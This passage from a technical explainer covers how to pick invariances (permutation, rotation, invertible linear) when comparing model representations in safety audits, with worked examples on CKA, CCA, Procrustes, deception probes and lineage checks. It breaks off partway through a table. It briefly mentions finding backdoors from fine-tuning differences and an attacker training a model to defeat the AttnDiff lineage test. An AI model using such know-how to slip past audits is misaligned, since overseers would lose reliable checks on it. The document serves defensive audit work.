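# Choosing Invariances When Comparing Model Representations for Safety Audits

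## What auditors compare and what invariance means

Comparing representations means measuring how similar two neural networks' internal activity is when both process the same inputs. Neuroscientists developed the practice to compare brain recordings with computer models, and machine learning researchers adopted it to study how networks learn. Safety auditors, who examine AI models for dangerous properties, now use it to check whether different models share an internal feature, such as a pattern of activity that accompanies deception, in which case a detector built for one model might work on another. They also use it to check whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changed how a model works inside.

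Every comparison method counts some differences between two networks and ignores others. The differences it ignores are its invariances, and they limit what an audit can find.

### Two models and 450 prompts

Suppose an auditor has a language model, a second model trained from it, and a list of prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies such a pair using the 450 prompts in XSTest, a test suite of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming vocabulary. For example, XSTest pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. One of the models was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. Tsatsos picked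 a layer and averaged the vector over the last eight tokens (word fragments) of each prompt, which gave 4,096 numbers per prompt.

Stacking those vectors gives an activation matrix X with 450 rows and 4,096 columns, or n rows and d columns in general. Each row is the activation vector for one prompt, and each column holds the values of one coordinate across all the prompts. Auditors usually subtract each column's mean before comparing anything. Running the second model on the same prompts in the same order gives a matrix Y, so row 17 belongs to the same prompt in both matrices. It is much harder to tell whether column 17 of X has anything to do with column 17 of Y.

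Auditors rarely need all 4,096 coordinates. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input from its row. A linear probe computes the score w · x + b for a row x, where w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is an offset. The weights w define a direction in the activation space, and moving x at right angles to w does not change the score. Subtracting the average row for safe prompts from the average row for unsafe prompts also gives a direction, called the mean-difference direction, and takes less computation. Tsatsos calls the one computed from XSTest the safety direction. The same calculation with deceptive and honest examples gives a candidate "deception direction". The probes in Tsatsos's study, trained on four base models, reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt absent from their training data. AUROC is the probability that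 a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers can use a direction to probe for a concept, or to steer a model toward the concept by pushing the activations along that direction while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So an auditor who asks whether two models share a deception direction has to specify whether that means the direction for detecting deception or the one for steering it.

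### When columns correspond and when they do not

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) compared six models that different companies trained from scratch. The models' residual streams have 2,560, 3,840 or 4,096 coordinates, so in 11 of the 15 possible pairings the two matrices have different numbers of columns.

Equal widths would not solve the problem, because networks that compute the same function can have different coordinates. In the simplest case, only the order of the units differs. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the algebra showing that reordering a layer's hidden units in a plain feed-forward network leaves every output unchanged if the weights on either side are reordered to match. A unit's position in the layer is therefore arbitrary and depends on the random numbers that training started from.

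The residual stream allows more freedom. Han (2026) demonstrates this in a few lines of code in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*. Let h be an activation vector and W the weights that the next layer applies to it, so that the result is hW. If we transform the vector to hQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), and replace the weights with QᵀW, the new result is hQQᵀW, which equals hW because QQᵀ is the identity. The activations have changed, but the model behaves exactly as before.

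A real transformer also normalises its vectors, and Karasan (2026) shows in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that the type of normalisation determines which rotations can preserve the model's function. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change, so any orthogonal change of coordinates can preserve the function once the learned scaling factors are folded into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which limits the allowed transformations to those that leave the all-ones direction in place. With thousands of coordinates, there are still a huge number of these transformations.

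Measurements on trained networks agree with the algebra. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs across five GPT-2 models. For each neuron in one model, it found the best-matching neuron in each of the others and subtracted from their correlation the correlation that a randomly rotated layer would have given. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, exceeded 0.5. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared two image models with the same width and design but different pre-training data. The activations had almost no similarity coordinate by coordinate, but linear CKA, a score that compares the two models' tables of inner products between inputs, was high. Fitting an orthogonal map from one model to the other then raised the coordinate-wise similarity a good deal.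 Any fitted map would raise it somewhat, so the high CKA, which involves no fitting, is better evidence that the two models arrange their inputs alike in different coordinates.

Individual axes matter in layers where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) randomly rotated the layers of a trained image network just before this nonlinearity, then retrained the layers after them. Accuracy fell about as far as if the rotated layers had never been trained. Even so, two networks trained from different random starts do not settle on the same axes. The residual stream has no obvious nonlinearity of this kind, so an auditor who compares residual streams has to account for both rotation and reordering, while one who compares neurons inside a layer mostly has to account for reordering.

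Fine-tuning is different because it starts from the base model's finished weights. Those weights already fix one of the equivalent coordinate systems, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning favors switching to another. Brown and colleagues found a related effect when they copied only the first two blocks of one network into a second and froze them. The neurons in the two networks' later layers lined up far better than without the shared blocks, even though those layers had trained separately. For language models, Tsatsos reports that fine-tuning on reasoning traces from a stronger model (distillation) left each prompt's activation vector at a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's, where 1 means the same direction. Some checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning stayed at 0.9998 or higher.

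This correspondence is still only approximate. In Tsatsos's data, the safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its distilled or instruction-tuned successors. Even so, a base-model probe applied to the successors without adjustment lost at most 0.011 AUROC on XSTest, and sometimes gained. A few residual-stream coordinates take very large values and can dominate a raw cosine. The raw cosines between safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single model family, so Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring the angles.

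### Four families of ignored differences

A comparison measure m takes two activation matrices and returns a number. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the standard definition of invariance, under which m is invariant to a family of transformations if m(X, Y) stays the same when any member of the family is applied to X and any member to Y. If a member of the family can turn one representation into another, the two are equivalent under m and cannot be distinguished using m, however much data is collected.

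A two-coordinate example shows what each family discards. Four prompts are represented by the points A = (3, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−3, 0) and D = (0, −1), which form a diamond three times as wide as it is high.

| What happens to the diamond | A | B | Distance A to C | Distance B to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Swap the two coordinates | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | 6 | 2 |
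| Rotate by 30 degrees | (2.60, 1.50) | (−0.50, 0.87) | 6 | 2 |
| Rotate by 30 degrees and double | (5.20, 3.00) | (−1.00, 1.73) | 12 | 4 |
| Divide the first coordinate by 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

An auditor who allows no invariance subtracts one table from the other and counts every row of the toy table after the first as a change. This makes sense only where the coordinates already correspond.

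A permutation-invariant measure ignores the order of the columns. Swapping two columns swaps the axes, so a diamond that lay flat now stands on its tip, and the measure treats both positions as the same. It still detects a 30-degree rotation, because reordering the axes cannot tilt the diamond.

Measures with orthogonal invariance ignore rotations and reflections, which include every permutation. These transformations preserve all distances between prompts and the angles between them as seen from the origin. Most measures of this type also ignore isotropic scaling, the multiplication of every coordinate by the same number, so only relative distances count. The diamond may tilt and grow, but it stays three times as wide as it is high. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) adopts orthogonal invariance as its default and calls it "a principled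 middle ground".

A measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations is also unaffected by any stretching, squashing or shearing that can be undone. It treats the flat diamond and the square in the last row of the table as identical. These transformations preserve whatever an ideal linear probe could extract. If A now stands for the matrix of the transformation, then Xw = (XA)(A⁻¹w), so any probe w on the old activations has an exact counterpart on the new ones. But the transformations can change how prominent a feature is. Suppose the long axis of the diamond separates deceptive from honest prompts and the short axis separates two topics. Squashing the diamond into the square makes deception no more prominent than topic, and a measure with this invariance can't detect the change.

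The four families are nested, so a wider one ignores everything a narrower one ignores. Rescaling each coordinate by its own factor is a common transformation that fits badly into this sequence, because it is an invertible linear map but not an orthogonal one. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a measure that ignores both rotations and these rescalings must ignore every invertible linear transformation, since the two combine to give all of them.

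Subtracting the column means is also a choice of invariance, though few people list it as one. It makes a measure ignore any constant vector added to all of a model's activations. This is usually desirable when comparing separately trained models, but it can remove the most telling evidence when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the plain difference between the two models' activations, with no alignment step, and an AI agent given these differences could identify what the fine-tuning had been about. The method worked about as well when comparing the raw base model with a fine-tuned chat model, even though that difference also includes the effects of all the ordinary chat training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction, averaged over generic text,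 to search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. Centring each model's columns separately on that text would have set the average difference to zero.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a measure counts a harmless difference. Karasan found a clear case in a procedure that uses a model's activations to decide whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The procedure counts how many components of the activation matrix stand out from a reference, which it builds by shuffling each column separately. This reference depends on the choice of coordinates. When Karasan rewrote five models in new coordinates without changing what they compute, the median rate of flipped decisions was 26%. Rerunning the procedure in the original coordinates with new random seeds flipped none of 1,200 decisions.

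Orthogonal invariance does not prevent every false alarm. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) transformed three image classifiers without changing their outputs, in part by rescaling each unit in the last hidden layer by its own factor. A measure that depended only on function would have given a distance of zero between the original and transformed representations. The Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after the best rotation of one representation onto the other, was between 632 and 1,471.

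A miss is the opposite error, in which the measure ignores a difference that matters. Han corrupted a language model and then restored its internal activations until their layer-by-layer CKA with the original's reached about 0.99. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's, and its top prediction almost never matched the original's. When Han instead trained the corrupted model to match the original's outputs, perplexity returned to within about 1% of the original's and the top predictions agreed 98% of the time, although the activations were no better aligned than before.

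Suppose a rotation Q changes the activations h to hQ, but the next layer's weights W stay the same. That layer now computes hQW, which is generally nonsense, yet CKA between the old and new activations is still exactly 1. Ignoring a rotation is safe only if the layers that use the activations have been rotated to match, and a measure computed only from activations cannot show whether they have been.

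Because the families are nested, an auditor cannot reduce both errors just by switching to a wider or narrower one. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps would not have flagged the rescaled classifiers, but it would also have missed the flattened diamond.

### How the measures developed

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed the problem of columns that do not correspond before deep learning researchers took it up. The paper dealt with neuroscience, where the units of a computer model have no obvious counterparts among the cells or scanner voxels of a brain recording. For each system, the researcher computes a table of dissimilarities between every pair of stimuli, then compares the tables instead of the units. The tables can be compared directly because their rows and columns all refer to stimuli.

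Machine learning researchers first tried comparing neurons directly. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and compared both single neurons and groups of neurons across them. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of columns in two matrices that correlate best. They trained two small networks on the same toy task from different random starts. The most active neurons in the two networks looked unrelated, but the best-aligned combinations were nearly identical. CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of either matrix. Raghu and colleagues considered this an advantage because it allows comparisons between layers and architectures with no natural alignment.

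Kornblith and colleagues argued against invariance to all invertible linear transformations. They proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. An auditor with 450 prompts and 4,096 coordinates is well past that threshold. They also argued that the relative size of directions is informative, because networks from different random starts develop similar large components. They proposed CKA, which ignores only rotations, reflections and isotropic scaling.

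Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, found that neither CKA nor the existing CCA scores satisfied the triangle inequality, the rule that two things close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Without it, methods that cluster large collections of networks lose their guarantees. Shape metrics satisfy the inequality by taking the smallest distance over a chosen group of transformations. Permutations give a stricter comparison than rotations, and rescaling the data first extends the method to all invertible linear maps.

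The choice of setting still matters. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) describes experiments from 2021 showing that the measures disagree about changes known to alter what a network computes, and work from 2023 showing that CKA can be pushed to arbitrary values with hardly any change in the network's function.

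## Deciding which differences an audit should ignore

An auditor should decide which differences to ignore before picking a measure. The decision depends on which changes of coordinates a model's own weights can cancel, what the models' outputs already imply about their representations, and what will read the activations. The audit question then determines how much of the possible variation to ignore.

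### Changes that the weights can cancel

The simplest difference to ignore is the order of the hidden neurons, since the neighbouring weights can compensate for it, as the previous section explained. A transformer's feed-forward layer computes φ(xW₁)W₂, where the nonlinearity φ applies the same function to every coordinate. Applying a reordering P before or after φ therefore gives the same result, φ(zP) = φ(z)P, and W₂ can be adjusted to undo it. This doesn't work for a rotation Q, because φ(zQ) generally differs from φ(z)Q.

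In the residual stream, the next layer's weights can also cancel a rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that this works across whole transformers in *SliceGPT*, a paper about compressing language models. Let X be the residual stream, with one row per token. Each block normalises X, multiplies it by an input matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear operation σ (attention or the feed-forward nonlinearity), multiplies the result by an output matrix W_out, and adds it to X. Now pick an orthogonal matrix Q and make four replacements:

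- The embedding matrix E, which turns tokens into vectors, becomes EQ.
- Every W_in becomes QᵀW_in.
- Every W_out becomes W_outQ.
- The final matrix W_head, which turns vectors into token scores, becomes QᵀW_head.

The stream now starts as XQ. RMSNorm does not interfere with the rotation, so RMSNorm(XQ) = RMSNorm(X)Q. The block multiplies this by QᵀW_in, Q and Qᵀ cancel, and σ receives exactly the input it had before. The block's output then passes through W_outQ, so the block adds its usual contribution in rotated form, and the stream is still the original stream times Q. The same steps repeat at every later block until QᵀW_head removes the rotation. (Any learned scaling factors in RMSNorm have to move into W_in first.)

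Because all blocks add to the same residual stream, the rotation Q must be the same at every layer. An auditor who fits a separate rotation at each layer allows more freedom than this symmetry does. Fitting one rotation at layer 10 and checking it at layer 20 is a stricter test.

LayerNorm models need one extra step, because LayerNorm also subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The model then behaves like an RMSNorm model, and every rotation cancels. An auditor can do the equivalent by subtracting from each activation vector its own average across coordinates. This differs from subtracting column means.

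*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) adds a single overall scale to the list, since RMSNorm removes any constant factor. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that Q can also be rectangular, so a wider model can compute exactly the same function as a narrower one. One exception is an architecture that normalises a block's output, using learned scaling factors, just before adding it to the stream. No matrix follows to absorb those factors, so the model depends on its particular axes.

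Inside an attention head, more transformations leave the model's output unchanged. Each head computes queries and keys, whose inner products determine how much one token draws on another, and values, which carry the content that moves between tokens. The values affect the output only through their product with the head's output matrix, so any invertible matrix can be applied to the values if its inverse is applied to the output matrix. Queries and keys could in principle be transformed just as freely, but most current models use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) shows that this leaves two free parameters per pair, a rotation angle and a scale. Heads that share keys must also share the transformation applied to those keys.

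| Activations | Changes that neighbouring weights can cancel |
|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation or reflection and one overall scale, the same at every layer |
| Feed-forward neurons with GELU, a common smooth nonlinearity | Reordering |
| Feed-forward neurons in gated layers, as in Llama models | Reordering, and a separate non-zero factor for each neuron |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible linear map |
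| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | One rotation and one scale for each pair of coordinates |

The third row follows from a rescaling that *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) also describes. Gated layers multiply two branches together, and the next matrix can cancel a factor applied to the ungated branch. The factor can be negative, so an auditor matching neurons in such a layer should use the absolute correlation, which ignores the factor's size and sign.

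No single measure suits every component of a model. A measure that ignores rotations suits the residual stream, but it ignores too many differences for neurons and too few for attention value vectors.

These symmetries also account for much of the difference between real models. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly. After applying function-preserving transformations of this kind, Theus and colleagues could interpolate between separately trained image transformers, and between GPT-2 models, with little or no loss in performance. Li and Shen extended the method to larger models. They could average two 160-million-parameter language models almost without loss, but some loss remained for models with billions of parameters. Both groups tuned the transformations to make the averaged model work, so their results show that a good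 alignment exists, but not that an auditor would find it from activations alone.

### Coordinates that training favours

Trained models do not spread their activity evenly over the coordinates, even when rotations make no difference to the function. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took values far outside the normal range.

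Kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, can measure the effect without a threshold. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations, so the extreme values were aligned with the coordinate axes.

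Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes did not remove the extreme values. The trained model also did not depend on its axes, since rotating all its weight matrices raised the loss by much less than it varies between random seeds. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails vanished from the stream and appeared in the coordinates where the layers compute. The tails nearly disappeared everywhere when each connection had a different rotation. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one.

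That left Adam, the optimiser they had used for training, as the most likely cause. Adam scales each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. Squaring each coordinate does not commute with rotation, so Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes even where the model's function does not. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional, but later work supports it. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that computes its running averages in rotated coordinates, and the extreme activations almost disappeared.

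*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tests the same property inside attention heads. Singh made two copies of a transformer that computed the same function but differed by a rotation within each head. Under plain gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent apart from rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Copies that differ only in the order or signs of their coordinates do stay equivalent under Adam. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices.

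Adam therefore explains why large values settle on some axis, but not why they would settle on the same axis in two separate training runs. An auditor comparing separately trained models can still ignore rotations, losing only information about the optimiser's effects. A base model and its fine-tuned version have large values on the same axes, which is one more reason to compare them coordinate by coordinate.

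Extreme values can still influence a comparison that ignores rotations. A rotation spreads a direction with unusually large activations over more coordinates but does not shrink it, so that direction can still dominate the inner products between inputs and any score computed from them.

### What equal outputs imply

The symmetries discussed so far come from the architecture. Models with different architectures can also produce the same outputs, and an auditor may want to know how much their representations can differ when they do.

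*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact answer for the last layer. It applies to models in which the probability of output y given input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the final activation vector, called the embedding in this literature, and g(y) is a vector for each possible next token, called the unembedding. The result requires a diversity condition, which is that the embeddings and the unembeddings, each measured from a reference point, must span all m dimensions of the space. GPT-2 meets this condition easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

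The theorem is that if two such models give the same probabilities for all inputs and outputs, and one of them satisfies the condition, then an invertible linear map takes the embeddings of one to those of the other. The proof is short. Choose a reference token y₀ and write g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). Taking the difference of two log probabilities removes the normalising constant:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · g₀(y)

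If a second model (f′, g′) gives the same probabilities, then f(x) · g₀(y) = f′(x) · g′₀(y) for every x and y. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the vectors g₀(y) for m tokens, chosen so that these vectors are linearly independent, and let L′ be the matrix of g′₀(y) for the same tokens. Then f(x)L = f′(x)L′, so f(x) = f′(x)A with A = L′L⁻¹. The matrix A does not depend on x, and it is invertible because the embeddings f(x) span the space.

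Conversely, if we apply any invertible matrix to the embeddings and compensate in the unembeddings, every probability stays the same. Equal outputs therefore determine the final representation only up to an invertible linear map, which is the best argument for a measure that ignores all such maps.

However, the argument covers only the last representation before the output, while auditors often look for features in the middle layers. It also requires the two models to have the same number of dimensions and the same set of tokens. If both models end in RMSNorm, their final representations can differ in fewer ways than the theorem allows. After the learned scaling factors are moved into the unembeddings, all the final vectors have the same length. On a sufficiently varied set of inputs, the only linear maps between two such sets of vectors are rotations and reflections.

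### When outputs are only close

Two real models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers usually measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log probability, weighted by the probability one model assigns. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even an arbitrarily small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations.

This is because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the difference adds only about 0.000013 to the KL divergence. But the token's logit (the score that a model converts into a probability), measured relative to that of a likely token, differs by 13.8 between the two models. A model's logits for unlikely tokens depend on the geometry of its representation as much as its logits for likely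 tokens do.

The proof constructs two models. In the first, the inputs form clusters, each close to the vector of the token that the model predicts. The second has the same token vectors in a different arrangement, with each cluster moved with its token. Each input keeps the same angle to its predicted token, but its angles to all the other tokens change. As the token vectors in both models are lengthened, the models assign almost all probability to the same tokens, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. Lengthening the token vectors doesn't move the input embeddings, and for some rearrangements no linear map relates the two models' embeddings.

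This also happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and found pairs that performed similarly well but had clearly dissimilar representations. The cause appeared to be much the same as in the construction.

A different distance between outputs, the logit distance, does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) that when this distance is small, the mean canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings is close to 1, so an invertible linear map nearly relates them. The squared distance is the average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖², where u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' logit vectors for input x, each shifted so that its entries average zero. The guarantee weakens if the logits hardly vary along one of the representation's dimensions,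 because a small difference in the logits can then accompany a large difference in the embeddings.

KL divergence can bound the logit distance only if no probability is too small. If every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier at least 23 million. Even at a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound would allow a squared logit distance of more than 23,000, so it is useless in practice.

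This affects audits of distilled models, which developers often train by minimising the KL divergence from a stronger model's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues compared this method with training on logit distance, using synthetic data and two image datasets. Students trained on logit distance had representations closer to the teacher's, and linear probes recovered the teacher's concepts from them more reliably. So a student can match its teacher's answers closely without keeping the direction that a deception probe relies on. If the two models share a vocabulary, an auditor with access to both can compute the logit distance directly. Similar benchmark scores or a low KL divergence do not guarantee that this distance is small.

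### What reads the representation

A representation matters because a later layer of the model, an auditor's probe, or a deployment monitor uses it. Which differences are harmless depends on how flexible that layer, probe, or monitor is.

As the previous section showed, an invertible linear map doesn't affect how well an ideal linear probe can perform, but most real probes limit the size of their weights. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. Suppose honest and deceptive prompts differ by 1 unit along some direction in one model and by 0.01 in another. To produce the same output, a probe on the second model needs a weight 100 times as large, which makes the penalty 10,000 times as large. An unpenalised probe could use this difference equally well in both models, but a penalised one may barely use it in the second.

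Rotations are harmless to both kinds of probe. If the activations become XQ, the weights Qᵀw give the same output and have the same norm as w, so the penalty does not change.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect this reasoning to the standard measures. They fit a linear decoder to each of two representations to predict the same list of target values, one per input. They then score how well the two decoders' predictions agree and average the score over all possible lists of targets. If large weights are penalised, the normalised average equals linear CKA. If large outputs are penalised instead, the average is a CCA score. CCA ignores invertible maps and CKA does not, because such a map changes the size of the weights a decoder needs but does not change its best output. The Procrustes distance is stricter,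 in that a small distance guarantees a small average disagreement between decoders, but the reverse holds only for representations that vary mainly along a few directions.

Averaging over all targets is a weakness for safety work because an auditor usually cares about one. Two models' decoders can make similar predictions for most targets but different ones for the target that separates deceptive from honest prompts. The method of Harvey and colleagues also works with a fixed target, so an auditor can set z to the deception labels and compare the two decoders' predictions.

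Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, generalise from linear decoders to any set of allowed predictors. They define the usable information about Y in a representation Z as the amount by which Z reduces the lowest prediction error that a predictor in the set can reach, measured by cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. If a feature is encoded in a complicated way, Z may contain no usable information about it for a linear predictor but plenty for a neural network. Two representations that differ under a restricted set of predictors can therefore be equivalent under a more flexible set.

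They also show that equivalence has to hold in both directions. A layer's output can always be computed from its input, but the input can't always be recovered from the output, because the layer may have discarded information. So finding a map from model A's activations to model B's shows only that A contains the information B uses. Two models that retain the same information about deception are equivalent for that task, even if they keep different details about grammar or topic.

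A fixed probe is the least flexible way to read a representation. If an auditor trained a probe on a base model and wants to keep using it after fine-tuning, any change along the probe's direction matters, including a rotation that the auditor could easily compensate for by training a new probe.

### Why a larger family is weaker evidence

Ignoring more differences helps an audit avoid false alarms, but it also makes low distances easier to obtain. Let F be a family of transformations and G a larger family that contains it. Let d_F(X, Y) be the smallest value of ‖X − T(Y)‖ over all T in F, and define d_G(X, Y) the same way over G. The T that gives the minimum over F is also in G, so d_G(X, Y) ≤ d_F(X, Y).

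We can see the effect by comparing the wide diamond from the earlier example to a rotated square. The diamond has corners at (±3, 0) and (0, ±1). The square has corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) before we turn it by 30 degrees.

| Transformations allowed on the square | Distance that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 3.18 |
| Reordering the coordinates | 3.18 |
| Rotations and reflections | 2.83 |
| Rotations, reflections and one overall scale | 2.00 |
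| Any invertible linear map | 0 |

Every row compares the same two shapes. A distance of 0 in the last row shows only that both are two-dimensional, while a 0 in the first row would mean that they were identical.

An auditor should therefore allow the smallest family that covers the harmless differences, and should never compare distances computed over different families. The inequality applies only to distances found by minimisation. Linear CKA is not computed that way, so the inequality does not determine how a CKA score should compare with a CCA score.

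### Three audit questions

The same two models can call for different invariances, depending on what the auditor wants to know.

| Audit question | Differences to ignore | Differences to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Do two separately trained models share a feature? | Rotations and reflections of the residual stream, overall scale and constant offsets; order, when comparing neurons | Which inputs lie close together; how prominent the feature is relative to others |
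| Did fine-tuning change how a model works? | Variation between repeated measurements of the same model; any known change of coordinates, after undoing it | Rotations, stretches and shifts relative to the base model, including changes in the average activation |
| Does one model descend from another? | Changes of coordinates, the number and order of layers and heads, and the effects of later training, pruning or merging | Peculiarities that separately trained models do not share |

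The row for shared features applies when the auditor will fit a new, penalised probe to each model. If the probes have no penalty and there are many more inputs than coordinates, the auditor can reasonably ignore all invertible linear maps.

A fine-tuned model normally keeps the same coordinates as its original, and aligning the two before comparing them could remove the change the auditor is looking for. But the auditor should check that nobody has changed the coordinates on purpose. SliceGPT, for instance, rotates a model's residual stream before deleting the least important coordinates. A raw comparison between such a model and its original would show a large difference at every layer, most of it harmless. If similarity is low in the raw comparison but high under a rotation-invariant measure, the coordinates may have been rotated.

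A lineage check tests whether a model of uncertain origin derives from a known one. An auditor might run one because the known model has a documented flaw that its descendants could inherit. The check has to ignore more than harmless coordinate changes, since descendants can differ from their ancestor in behavior and even in number of layers.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *AttnDiff* for this task. It uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never intersect" and one that they "always intersect". For each pair and each attention head, it records how much every token attends to every earlier one. It then subtracts one prompt's table of attention weights from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference, which summarise how strongly the changed word redirected the head's attention. AttnDiff collects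 these values in a matrix with one row per prompt pair and compares two models' matrices using linear CKA.

This design gets its invariances in two stages. The coordinate changes in the first table of this section don't affect attention weights, so AttnDiff ignores these changes before it applies CKA. CKA then ignores the order of the heads. It can also compare models with different numbers of heads or layers, because it works with the 60-by-60 tables of inner products between prompt pairs. Zhang and colleagues also tried CCA-based scores, which gave unrelated models a higher average similarity (0.24 to 0.31, against 0.16 for CKA).

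Models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B scored between 0.986 and 0.999 against the original, and pruned versions scored at least 0.988. In a test with 36 descendants and 33 unrelated models, the AUROC was 0.988. REEF, an earlier method that compares hidden representations, reached 0.987, so the advantage of using attention was small.

These figures understate how much the choice of threshold matters. Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated model families score below 0.22 in their main comparison. But judging from the precision and recall in their larger test, a threshold of 0.25 caught every descendant and wrongly flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated models. A threshold of 0.90 flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 of the 36 descendants.

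A high score is also no evidence that two models behave alike. Llemma, a mathematics model that Zhang and colleagues list with 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, still scored 0.986 against Llama-2-7B. A lineage check requires that stability, but the same stability makes the score unsuitable for identifying what fine-tuning changed.

Someone hiding a model's origin could also train the model to defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with one pair of related Gemma-2 models and a short training run. When the attacker knew 12 of the 60 prompt pairs, the score on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but the score on a fresh set of 60 pairs stayed at 0.991. An auditor can therefore protect the test by keeping some prompts private, at least against an attack of this size.

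## What CCA, CKA, Procrustes and shape metrics each ignore

Once an auditor has decided which differences to ignore, they need a measure that ignores those and little else. The choice also depends on how much weight a measure gives to each direction in the activations. Linear CKA and the Procrustes angle ignore exactly the same differences, but they can give very different estimates of the size of those that remain.

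### Four inputs and three changes

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and an auditor records its activations on four inputs. The first coordinate separates two topics. The second is positive for deceptive inputs and negative for honest ones.

| Input | Original | (a) Rotated by 90 degrees | (b) Second coordinate deleted | (c) Second coordinate times five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1, deceptive | (10, 1) | (−1, 10) | (10, 0) | (10, 5) |
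| Topic 1, honest | (10, −1) | (1, 10) | (10, 0) | (10, −5) |
| Topic 2, deceptive | (−10, 1) | (−1, −10) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 5) |
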